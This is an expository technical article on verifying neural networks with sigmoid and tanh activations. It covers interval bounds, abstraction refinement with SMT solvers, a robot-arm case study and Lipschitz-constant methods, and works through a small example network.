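# Linear approximation of sigmoid and tanh for verifying neural networks with smooth activations

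## The verification question and the slopes of sigmoid and tanh

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given region. Testing cannot do this, because even a small region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. The difficulty of a proof depends a good deal on the network's activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies to a weighted sum of its inputs. Two of the oldest activation functions are the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with values between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), with values between −1 and 1. Both are smooth curves with no straight segments. Most verifiers that handle them replace each curve with a simpler region guaranteed to contain it, such as the strip between two straight lines, and then use that region in the proof.

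### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network computes in layers, without loops. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. An activation function σ then acts on each entry of the result before it passes to the next layer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, write a three-layer network as f₃ ∘ σ ∘ f₂ ∘ σ ∘ f₁, where each f has the form Wx + b. The weighted sum z that enters a neuron's activation function is called its pre-activation.

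A verification query pairs a region of inputs with a property of the outputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls these the precondition and the postcondition, as in the verification of ordinary programs. Whenever the input meets the precondition, the output must meet the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. In one of the book's examples, a network advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network scores every possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The score for doing nothing should stay low when the intruding aircraft is distant and slow. Specifically, if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then that score must be below 1,500.

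Local robustness, the most studied property, is a query of the same kind. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, say a photograph it labels "dog", if every input within a radius ε of x₀ gets the same label. Under the usual measure of distance, the ℓ∞ norm, each input value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the region is a box. Zhang and colleagues' postcondition requires the score of the original label minus the score of any other label to stay positive throughout the box. A classifier with ten labels therefore gives nine inequalities to prove. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method completes the proof, and most verifiers look for it by binary search.

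### What a proof settles and what a failure leaves open

A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) instead uses "complete" for a verifier that raises no false alarms. Researchers generally treat soundness as more important. In the field's annual competition, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

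An approximate method can be sound as long as it errs only by overestimating the set of outputs. Let R be the set of outputs that the network produces on the input region, and suppose that a method computes a larger set S which contains R. If every point of S satisfies the property, so does every point of R, and the proof is valid for the real network even though the method never computed R. If some point of S violates the property, S alone does not determine whether that point belongs to R.

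Suppose a network's largest output on the region is 0.46 and a method returns 0.6 as an upper bound. This proves that the output stays below 0.7. The bound is too loose to verify a limit of 0.48, which the network satisfies, and it doesn't distinguish that case from a limit of 0.45, which the network violates.

Pulina and Tacchella built a verifier on this asymmetry in their 2010 paper *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. If their abstract network is safe, the concrete one is safe too, but an input that violates the property in the abstract network may not violate it in the concrete one. Such an input is called a spurious counterexample. Running the concrete network on the input shows whether the violation is genuine. A genuine violation ends the query, which otherwise stays open because some other input in the region might still violate the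 property. The organisers of the 2026 competition similarly checked the counterexamples that tools submitted by running each network on the submitted input with one fixed version of the software.

### Two straight pieces, or none

Much of the verification literature deals with a different activation function, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is linear on each side of zero. Let [l, u] be the interval of values that a pre-activation can take over the input region. If [l, u] lies on one side of zero, the neuron is linear there, and its lower and upper linear bounds coincide with the function, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) points out. If [l, u] contains zero in its interior, a verifier can split the query by the sign of z and get a linear neuron in each half. Meng and colleagues count 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLU neurons. Checking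 them all soon becomes impractical, and the problem is NP-complete, but the number of combinations is finite, so a complete method exists.

Sigmoid and tanh are not linear on any interval, so however finely a verifier splits [l, u], a straight line only approximates each piece of the curve. No complete method is known for these activations, although their curvature does not rule one out. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verification for networks with these activations is decidable if and only if the theory of real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable, which is an open problem in logic.

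Restricted or relaxed forms of the question are easier. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights, and argues that it becomes decidable for deeper networks if every constraint can be relaxed by a small rational amount δ. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that a robust variant of verification is NP-complete for both sigmoid and tanh, as the exact problem is for ReLU. These results don't make a particular large network quick to verify, but they explain why most work on smooth activations has aimed at good sound approximations rather than exact answers.

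There has also been less work on verifying networks with smooth activations. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) describes most approaches since Pulina and Tacchella as either limited to piecewise linear activations such as ReLU or based on one abstraction per activation, fixed in advance. The benchmark overview by Ladner and colleagues lists sigmoid in four of 25 benchmarks, always alongside ReLU, and tanh in none.

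The smooth functions are still used mainly where their limited range is useful. In recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, a sigmoid often acts as a gate, multiplying a signal by a number between 0 and 1 to set how much of it passes on. Image generators need outputs in a fixed range for pixel brightness, and most of them use S-shaped functions such as sigmoid and tanh in the output layer, according to *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). Smooth functions are also used in controllers. *Verisig* deals with physical systems controlled by such networks, and Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) also consider safety-critical machinery in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*. One of the four competition benchmarks comes from electricity grids. In it, a ReLU network predicts how to run the grid, and a further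 stage containing sigmoids, sines and cosines measures how badly the prediction violates the grid's operating constraints.

### Slopes and shape

In place of straight pieces, sigmoid and tanh have limited slopes. Differentiating σ(z) = (1 + e^(−z))^(−1) by the chain rule gives

σ′(z) = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)),

because 1 − σ(z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). Write s for σ(z) and complete the square:

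s(1 − s) = 1/4 − (s − 1/2)².

The slope is therefore at most 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only at z = 0, where s = 1/2. Since s lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is positive everywhere and σ is increasing.

The same calculation would work for tanh, but it is quicker to express tanh through σ. The definition is tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)). Multiplying top and bottom by e^(−z) gives

tanh(z) = (1 − e^(−2z)) / (1 + e^(−2z)) = 2/(1 + e^(−2z)) − 1 = 2σ(2z) − 1.

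So tanh is a sigmoid at half the width and twice the height, moved down by 1. Halving the width doubles the slope, and so does doubling the height, which takes the limit from 1/4 to 1. To get the exact formula, put t = tanh(z), so that σ(2z) = (1 + t)/2. Then

tanh′(z) = 4σ′(2z) = 4 · (1 + t)/2 · (1 − t)/2 = 1 − t² = 1 − tanh²(z),

and this equals 1 only at z = 0. Because of the identity, a bound for one function carries over to the other after rescaling, and it is often enough to work with σ.

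The slopes fall quickly as z moves away from zero. They fall equally on both sides because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), which gives σ′(−z) = σ′(z).

| z | σ′(z) | tanh′(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| ±1 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| ±2 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

On an interval that does not contain zero, the slope is at most its value at the endpoint nearest zero, which is smaller than its value at zero. On [1, 3], for example, the slope of σ is at most 0.197.

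The second derivative describes how the curve bends:

σ″(z) = σ′(z)(1 − 2σ(z)).

Since σ′ is positive, the sign of σ″(z) depends only on 1 − 2σ(z), which is positive for z < 0, zero at z = 0 and negative for z > 0. The sigmoid is therefore convex below zero and concave above it, which is what "S-shaped function" means here. For tanh, the formula is tanh″(z) = −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)), which changes sign in the same way. Since σ″ is zero only at z = 0, σ is not a straight line on any interval. On the convex side, the chord between two points lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it; these positions are reversed on the concave side. An interval with zero in its interior has both a convex and a concave part, so choosing bounding lines there takes more care.

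A verifier's soundness depends on these textbook facts, and the ones about σ now have machine-checked proofs. In *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025) proved that σ is increasing and smooth and derived a formula for its derivatives of every order. They did this in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only after checking each step.

The mean value theorem turns a limit on slope into a limit on change. If a function g is continuous on [a, b] and differentiable between a and b, then there is a point c between them with g(b) − g(a) = g′(c)(b − a). The theorem gives no clue where c lies. For sigmoid and tanh that hardly matters, because the slope limits hold everywhere. For a ≤ b,

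0 ≤ σ(b) − σ(a) ≤ (b − a)/4,

0 ≤ tanh(b) − tanh(a) ≤ b − a.

The inequality is tight near zero and looser farther out. From −0.5 to 0.5 the sigmoid rises by 0.245, close to the limit of 0.25. From 2 to 3 it rises by only 0.072, but the limit is still 0.25. Replacing the global maximum slope with the slope at 2, the largest on that interval, lowers the limit to 0.105. Interval bounds require only that the functions increase, Lipschitz constants come from the slope limits, and the choice of enclosing lines depends on the S-shape.

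### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two sigmoid neurons and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1].

The pre-activations are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and each ranges over [−2, 2]. The output layer subtracts one activation from the other, and the property to prove is f ≤ 0.48. Zhang and colleagues use the same two sums on the same square in a worked example, but with a different output layer.

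Ordinary calculus finds the true maximum. The derivative with respect to x₂ is σ′(x₁ + x₂) + σ′(x₁ − x₂). Both terms are positive, so f always grows with x₂, and the maximum must lie on the edge x₂ = 1. Along that edge the derivative with respect to x₁ is

σ′(x₁ + 1) − σ′(x₁ − 1).

The slope σ′ is larger the closer its argument is to zero. For negative x₁, the number x₁ + 1 is closer to zero than x₁ − 1, so f is still rising. For positive x₁ it is the other way round and f falls. The maximum is at (0, 1), where

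f(0, 1) = σ(1) − σ(−1) = 2σ(1) − 1 = tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.4621.

The last step uses the identity between tanh and σ again. This point is the middle of an edge. At the two corners (1, 1) and (−1, 1) the output is only 0.381, so someone who tested only the corners of the square would badly underestimate the maximum.

The query can also be read as a local robustness property. Suppose a classifier outputs "low" when f ≤ 0.48 and "high" otherwise. At the origin f is 0, so the label is "low", and the property states that the label stays the same for every input within ℓ∞ distance 1. The argument above works for a square of any half-width r and gives a maximum of tanh(r/2), which reaches 0.48 at r ≈ 1.046, so no sound method can certify a larger radius.

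So the property holds, with the maximum about 0.018 below the limit. To prove it, a sound method must find an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by no more than this margin.

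## Interval bounds and the first encoding for an SMT solver

Interval propagation is the fastest way to bound a network's output. It starts from the range of each input and works forward layer by layer, computing an interval that contains every value each neuron can take. The activation step is easy because sigmoid and tanh are increasing. If a pre-activation lies in [l, u], the sigmoid's output lies in [σ(l), σ(u)] and tanh's lies in [tanh(l), tanh(u)].

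Weighted sums need slightly more care because weights can be negative. For a sum w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b, where each aᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ], the upper bound adds the largest possible value of each term, using uᵢ where the weight is positive and lᵢ where it is negative. The lower bound does the reverse. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

On the example network, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range over [−2, 2], so each sigmoid's output lies in [σ(−2), σ(2)] = [0.119, 0.881]. The output layer subtracts the second sigmoid from the first, so interval propagation gives f ≤ 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762 and, by symmetry, f ≥ −0.762. The upper bound is 0.30 above the true maximum and far too loose to prove the limit of 0.48.

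### Where the looseness comes from

Each step of that calculation is exact on its own, since the pre-activations do reach −2 and 2 and the sigmoids do reach 0.119 and 0.881. But an output of 0.762 requires the first pre-activation to be 2, which happens only at (1, 1), and the second to be −2, which happens only at (−1, 1), so x₁ would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The intervals give the range of each neuron but not how the two neurons depend on the same inputs. The arithmetic would be identical for a network with four separate inputs, σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₃ − x₄), where 0.762 would be the correct maximum.

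In a deeper network this happens at every layer, and each layer passes its widened intervals on to the next. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* describes the resulting bounds as very coarse for the networks it studies, whose activation functions change during training. Intervals are still a useful first step. Ehlers (2017) uses them in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* to get initial bounds on every node, then tightens those bounds with linear programming.

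Cutting the input region into pieces also helps. In the example, the two neurons agree about x₂, since x₂ = 1 is the worst case for both, and conflict only over x₁. So it is enough to slice x₁. For x₁ in [a, a + h] and any x₂ in [−1, 1], the interval bound is

f ≤ σ(a + h + 1) − σ(a − 1).

Splitting the input's interval at zero lowers the bound from 0.762 to 0.612. With 22 equal slices, the largest bound is 0.4796, which proves the property; 21 slices narrowly fail. This takes very little computation because only one input in the example needs slicing. If a network had six such inputs, cutting each into 22 slices would produce more than 113 million boxes.

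### Cutting the sigmoid into cells

Pulina and Tacchella divided the activation function into pieces but did not divide the inputs. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be satisfied at once, then accounts for the inputs that the neurons share. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey that Pulina and Tacchella wrote with Leofante, Narodytska and others, describes the pair's 2010 paper as the first on automated verification of small conventional networks. Work from 2001 had analysed a network's accuracy mathematically but gave no verification algorithm.

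The networks in Pulina and Tacchella have one hidden layer of m sigmoid neurons and a linear output, ν(x) = c₁σ(y₁) + … + c_mσ(y_m) + d, where each yⱼ is a pre-activation. A network is safe if its output stays between two thresholds for every input in a box. The abstraction has one parameter, a width p > 0. It relies only on the slope bound, which means the sigmoid rises by at most p/4 over an interval of width p.

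Divide the pre-activation axis into cells of width p, starting at zero, and write ⟨z⟩ = p⌊z/p⌋ for the left end of the cell that contains z. Within that cell the sigmoid is at least σ(⟨z⟩) and at most σ(⟨z⟩) + p/4. Far from zero the sigmoid is almost flat, and one box can cover each tail. Let z₋ and z₊ be the points where σ(z₋) = p/4 and σ(z₊) = 1 − p/4. The abstract activation function takes an interval [a, b] of pre-activations and returns an interval of outputs:

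| Position of [a, b] | Enclosure of the sigmoid |
|---|---|
| b ≤ z₋ | [0, p/4] |
| a ≤ z₋ and b < z₊ | [0, σ(⟨b⟩) + p/4] |
| z₋ < a and b < z₊ | [σ(⟨a⟩), σ(⟨b⟩) + p/4] |
| z₋ < a and z₊ ≤ b | [σ(⟨a⟩), 1] |
| a ≥ z₊ | [1 − p/4, 1] |

The first and last rows take precedence where two rows apply. An interval from below z₋ to above z₊ fits none of the rows, and its obvious enclosure is [0, 1]. For a single pre-activation, the enclosure always has height p/4. With p = 0.5, for example, z = 0.7 lies in the cell from 0.5 to 1, and its enclosure [0.622, 0.747] contains the true value of 0.668.

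The printed formula appears to lack the outer factor p and to evaluate the sigmoid at ⌊z/p⌋, which must be a slip. At z = 0.7 it would give a lower bound of σ(1) = 0.731, which is above the true value, so the enclosure would be unsound. The paper also states that a smaller p always gives an enclosure inside the one for a larger p, but this isn't true in general because the cell boundaries move. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the upper bound at z = 0.45 rises from 0.625 to 0.699. Neither point affects the soundness of the method as defined above, and the boxes do get steadily shorter as p decreases.

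The paper treats only the sigmoid. The same construction works for tanh with p in place of p/4, because the slope of tanh is at most 1, and with −1 in place of 0 as the lowest output. For boxes of the same height, the tanh cells must be a quarter as wide.

A box of height p/4 fits closely only near zero. On the cell from 1 to 1.5, the sigmoid rises by 0.087, but the box is 0.125 high. Since the sigmoid is increasing, its values at the two ends of the cell would give a tighter box without making the solver do more work. Pulina and Tacchella instead apply the steepest slope everywhere, which keeps the definition simple.

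### The refinement loop

Their tool, NeVer, which Tacchella (2011), in *NeVer*, also presents, passes the abstract network to an existing solver called HySAT. For the example network, the constraints would be as follows:

- x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.
- If z₁ lies in a given cell, then the first neuron's output a₁ lies in that cell's box, and likewise for z₂ and a₂.
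- a₁ − a₂ > 0.48.

The edges of the boxes are computed in advance, so the solver handles no exponentials, only linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "if". The last constraint is the negation of the property. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the property is proved.

The method improves on intervals because both neurons refer to the same x₁ and x₂. The paper states its safety condition for every box of inputs inside the domain, but if the abstract network were applied to the whole square at once, its bounds would be no tighter than ±0.762, however small p was. The gain comes from considering single inputs or very small boxes, which is enough because the property concerns single inputs.

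If the constraints are satisfiable, HySAT returns a small box of inputs as evidence. NeVer tests the midpoint of this box on the real network. If the counterexample is spurious, NeVer divides p by a fixed number r, builds a finer abstraction and calls the solver again.

In the example with p = 0.5, the input (−1, 1) gives pre-activations 0 and −2. The first neuron's box is [0.5, 0.625]. The second neuron falls in the lower tail, so its box is [0, 0.125]. The abstract output can therefore reach 0.625, well over the limit, whereas the real output is 0.381. With r = 1.1, the next attempt uses p = 0.455.

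Pulina and Tacchella call this scheme counterexample-triggered abstraction refinement, to distinguish it from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique in software verification. A guided method examines the spurious counterexample to decide which part of the abstraction to improve, so in the example it might subdivide only the cells around 0 and −2. In NeVer the counterexample only triggers the next round, and every cell of every neuron shrinks by the same factor, including cells that did not contribute to the failure. Some later verifiers choose where to split, using bounds they have already computed.

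### How narrow the cells must be

The definition also shows how much precision a given p buys. Each neuron's box misses the true value by at most p/4, and the output layer multiplies that error by the size of the neuron's weight. The abstract output therefore exceeds the real one by at most

(p/4)(|c₁| + … + |c_m|).

In the example the weights are 1 and −1, so the overestimate is at most p/2. The true maximum is 0.0179 below the limit, so any p up to 0.0357 keeps the estimated maximum within the limit. The largest such p divides [−2, 2] into 112 cells for each neuron. Starting from p = 0.5 and dividing by 1.1 each time, NeVer would reach a small enough p after at most 28 refinements.

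The p/2 figure assumes that both neurons have their worst errors at the same time, which is impossible on some grids. If a whole number of cells fits into a length of 2, the left ends of the two cells are never more than 2 apart, and the abstract maximum is at most 0.4621 + p/4. Then 56 cells per neuron are enough.

The number of cells grows as the margin shrinks. For a limit of 0.47 instead of 0.48, the same calculation gives 254 cells per neuron. If the limit were exactly tanh(0.5), the loop would never end, because the property would be true and have no real counterexample, but the abstract maximum would stay slightly above the limit for every p.

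Two neurons with 112 cells each have 12,544 pairs of cells, and m neurons have 112ᵐ combinations. Because the neurons share inputs, many combinations are impossible, and a solver can discard large groups of them without checking each one. The number of combinations still grows much faster than the 2ⁿ for ReLU. On the example network, slicing the inputs takes 22 interval calculations, which is clearly less computation than using cells. Cells look better for a network with many inputs and very few neurons, like Pulina and Tacchella's.

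### The robot arm

The case study concerned the PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm with six joints. A network with three hidden neurons predicted one coordinate of the arm's tip from the six joint angles. Its 141 training examples came from a simulator, and in all of them the coordinate lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range the experimenters considered safe. The typical error in cross-validation was 0.024 metres, which they regarded as very satisfactory.

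Despite this small average error, some predictions fell outside the safe range. Starting with p = 0.5 and r = 1.1, NeVer found real violations of the limits ±0.35, ±0.45 and ±0.55 metres. The tightest range it proved was ±0.575, about 64% wider than intended. Much as in the example, the effort depended on the margin. NeVer proved ±0.6 on the first pass, in 0.79 seconds, but needed eleven passes and 6.16 seconds for ±0.575, by which time p had fallen to about 0.19. It took twelve passes to find a real counterexample for ±0.55.

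Pulina and Tacchella also measured what a small p costs. They repeated the easy check for ±0.65, which the coarsest abstraction already settles, at three widths:

| p | Variables | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

For one network with three hidden neurons, the number of variables grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, but the solver's time grows far faster. The first tenfold reduction in p multiplies the time by about 230, and the second by more than 3,000. This growth is why NeVer starts with wide cells and narrows them only when a proof fails.

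### Repairing the network

The paper's other idea was to use the spurious counterexamples for training. Pulina and Tacchella thought the real network might be inaccurate at the inputs where the abstract one exceeded the limit. The first such input in the check for ±0.575 supported this, as the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17.

They added this input to the training data with the simulator's answer and trained a new network, for which NeVer could prove a range of ±0.4. For comparison, they trained ten other networks, each with one randomly chosen extra example, and the tightest provable ranges for these were between ±0.47 and ±0.6. A second round brought the range down to ±0.355, against ±0.4 to ±0.56 for a new set of random controls. The targeted example gave a tighter range than all ten controls both times, which is decent evidence, but only for this network and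 this task. Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for the effect. They also saw cases where NeVer could no longer prove a bound after the network was retrained with one more example.

A simulator is not always available, so they automated the repair without one. NeVer labels the spurious counterexample with the network's own output, retrains, reduces p and tries again. It proved ±0.45 in three passes and 3.11 seconds. This success is rather surprising, since the added label is a value that the old network already produced. The proof also applies only to the final retrained network, not to the one the user started with. When they kept p at 0.5 and relied on retraining alone, the same range took 36 passes and 59 seconds. The added examples then amounted to about a quarter of the original data, with a high risk of overfitting.

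### After 2010

A blog commentary, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, raises some fair objections to the case study. Anyone who needs an output to stay within a range can clip it to that range. Ordinary geometry gives the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles, without a neural network. Repair requires repeated training, which took 0.64 seconds for this network but can take days or weeks for a large one. This last objection doesn't apply to verification, which needs no retraining.

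Pulina and Tacchella's follow-up work of 2011 and 2012 partly addressed the first two. According to Leofante and colleagues, it extended the method to further properties, including local ones, which concern only a particular region of inputs. Clipping does not guarantee a local property, because an output can be within its overall range and still be wrong for those inputs. The new robot-arm task was to predict internal forces and torques from joint positions and velocities, which is much harder to work out analytically.

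The follow-up also compared several SMT solvers on encodings of this kind. The encodings were hard even for the best solvers of the time, so the difficulty was not specific to HySAT. Leofante and colleagues put the practical limit of these early attempts at tens of activation functions, and Ehlers also judged that the 2010 approach scales only to small networks. The next comparison of general-purpose solvers on neural networks came more than ten years later, in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2023). Even solvers that reason about the exact sigmoid and tanh could verify networks with these activations only to a limited extent.

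Other researchers also cut the curve into pieces but changed the rest of the method. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* replaces the activation function with straight pieces, then combines a local search with a mixed-integer linear programming solver, which optimises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. It does not refine the pieces afterwards.

*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* drops the uniform width. It fixes the total number of straight pieces for the network and allocates them to neurons according to how much each neuron's error can affect the output. A second optimisation places the pieces along each curve. On its benchmarks, which range from 20 to 22,000 parameters, this consistently gave narrower output bounds than an equal allocation of pieces, in roughly the same total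 time. The benchmarks use trainable activation functions, whose shapes differ from neuron to neuron, so the gain for a network of identical sigmoids could well be smaller.

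## Lipschitz bounds from the maximum slope

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its output changes by at most L times the distance its input moves. Given L, a verifier can bound a network's outputs over a region by running the network once, at the region's centre. Every other output in the region differs from that one by at most L times the region's radius. For networks of sigmoid or tanh neurons, L follows from the maximum slope of the activation, which is 1/4 for sigmoid and 1 for tanh.

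### From slope bounds to a certified radius

Take two inputs that differ by Δx. After the first weight matrix they differ by W₁Δx, since the biases cancel, and the size of this difference is at most ‖W₁‖ times the size of Δx. The matrix norm ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ stretches any vector. The activation function then multiplies each entry of the difference by the slope of a chord of the curve, which is at most the slope bound g. Every later layer does the same, so for k layers of neurons followed by a linear output layer,

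L = gᵏ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ₊₁‖.

The matrix norm depends on the measure of distance. For ℓ∞ distance, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, it is the largest singular value.

In the example network, the first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the second is the single row (1, −1). Both have ℓ∞ norm 2, so L = 1/4 · 2 · 2 = 1. Since f is 0 at the origin and the square has half-width 1, the bound is −1 ≤ f ≤ 1. This is looser than the ±0.762 from interval propagation.

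The constant also gives a certified radius. Let m(x) be the score of the network's chosen label minus the score of a rival label, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of m. Within distance r of x₀, m can fall by at most L·r, so it stays positive as long as

r < m(x₀)/L.

The certified radius is the smallest of these ratios over all rival labels. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gives a version that needs only one constant, L₂, for the whole vector of scores in Euclidean distance. The radius is then the smallest margin divided by √2·L₂. The √2 is there because a margin is the difference of two scores, which can change by up to √2 times the distance the score vector moves. The margin's own constant is never more than √2·L₂, so computing it separately gives a radius at least as large.

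The example classifier changes its label when f exceeds 0.48, so its margin at the origin is 0.48. With L = 1, the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.48, less than half of the true radius of 1.046.

### Looseness and the factor of 1/4

The product of norms is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out along the direction that the next layer stretches most, with every neuron on the way at its steepest point. For example, the two weight matrices in 0.1σ(x₁) + σ(0.1x₂) have Euclidean norms of 1 and 1.005, and the sigmoid's maximum slope is 1/4, so the product bound is 0.251. The true constant is 0.035, because one of the two layers multiplies each input's contribution by 0.1.

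These overestimates multiply across layers, so a factor of 2 at each layer becomes a factor of about 1,000 after ten layers. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, likewise expect their own bounds to be loose for very deep networks because the bounds contain a product of norms.

Deep sigmoid networks are not automatically robust, even though the factor gᵏ = (1/4)ᵏ is tiny, because training can make the weights large enough to compensate. For example, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, any tanh network can be converted to a sigmoid network by doubling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and adjusting the biases. The new network computes the same function, so it is equally robust. The slope bound falls from 1 to 1/4 at each layer, but the two doublings contribute a factor of 4 that cancels this. Small slopes also shrink the margin along with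 L, and the radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L.

Using the right slope bound for the given weights is still worthwhile. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses 1/2 for sigmoid layers, and Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues describe sigmoid as having slopes between 0 and 1. Both choices give sound bounds, but they make them looser at every layer, by factors of 2 and 4 respectively, for no benefit.

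### Local bounds from slope intervals

If interval propagation gives an interval [l, u] for each pre-activation, the activation's slope can be bounded separately for each neuron. The minimum slope is at the endpoint farthest from zero, and the maximum is at the point of [l, u] nearest zero.

By the chain rule, the network's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives, is

Wₖ₊₁ Dₖ Wₖ ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes in one layer. Multiplying this out with slope intervals in place of exact slopes gives an interval for every partial derivative. A box is convex, so the straight path from its centre to any other point stays inside it, and the mean value theorem applies along that path. For a single output and ℓ∞ changes, L is the largest possible sum of the absolute partial derivatives.

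In the example both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so both slopes lie in [0.105, 0.25]. Then

∂f/∂x₁ = σ′(z₁) − σ′(z₂) lies in [−0.145, 0.145],

∂f/∂x₂ = σ′(z₁) + σ′(z₂) lies in [0.210, 0.500],

and L = 0.145 + 0.500 = 0.645. The exact constant is also easy to find here. For two slopes s₁ and s₂, |s₁ − s₂| + s₁ + s₂ is twice the larger slope, which is at most 0.5 and equals 0.5 at the origin.

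| Source of L | L in ℓ∞ | Bound on f | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 1.000 | ±1.000 | 0.480 |
| Slope intervals | 0.645 | ±0.645 | 0.789 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 0.500 | ±0.500 | 0.960 |
| True range of f | – | ±0.462 | 1.046 |

The radius in the second row takes into account that the slope intervals narrow as the square shrinks.

None of the three constants proves f ≤ 0.48, and the third cannot be improved. The product of norms, like interval propagation, does not account for the two neurons sharing x₁. Slope intervals remove part of this error, and the exact constant removes the rest. The bound is still too loose because the sigmoid saturates, or flattens away from zero. Between the origin and the true maximum at (0, 1), the slope of f falls from 0.5 to 0.393 and averages 0.462, but a Lipschitz bound uses 0.5 for the whole distance.

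A single number L also discards the signs of the derivatives. The interval for ∂f/∂x₂ is entirely positive, which proves that f increases with x₂, so its maximum lies on the edge x₂ = 1.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) derives the pre-activation intervals from Lipschitz bounds. It runs the network at the centre of a Euclidean ball, bounds how quickly each pre-activation can change, and multiplies by the ball's radius. It then uses the resulting slope intervals to compute the bound for the next layer. As the ball shrinks, the slope intervals of a smooth activation narrow to single values, and in the paper's experiments the Lipschitz estimates approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre.

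Their printed formula for tanh takes the upper slope from the endpoint with the smaller absolute value, even when the interval contains zero. On [−1, 2] this gives 0.42, but the slope at zero is 1, so the bound would be unsound. Their general definition, the largest slope anywhere on the interval, is correct. For sigmoid they always use 0.25 as the upper slope, which is sound but looser than necessary on intervals away from zero.

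### Slope limits as quadratic constraints

A better global constant than the norm product has to account for how the layers fit together. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues do this with LipSDP, which describes each neuron by a quadratic inequality. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation changes by Δz and its output by Δa. If every chord of the activation function has a slope between α and β, then

(Δa − αΔz)(Δa − βΔz) ≤ 0.

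One factor in the inequality is the change in the function's output minus the change along a line with the minimum slope α. The other is the same output change minus the change along a line with the maximum slope β. The two factors therefore cannot both be positive or both be negative. For sigmoid, α = 0 and β = 1/4. The inequality uses only these limits on the slope and no other information about the curve's shape.

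The aim is to show that ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for the smallest possible ρ. LipSDP looks for multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, one for each neuron, such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ Σ 2λᵢ(Δaᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δaᵢ)

for all values of Δx and Δa, including combinations that the network cannot produce. In a real network every term on the right is at least zero, so the left side is too, and √ρ is a Lipschitz constant.

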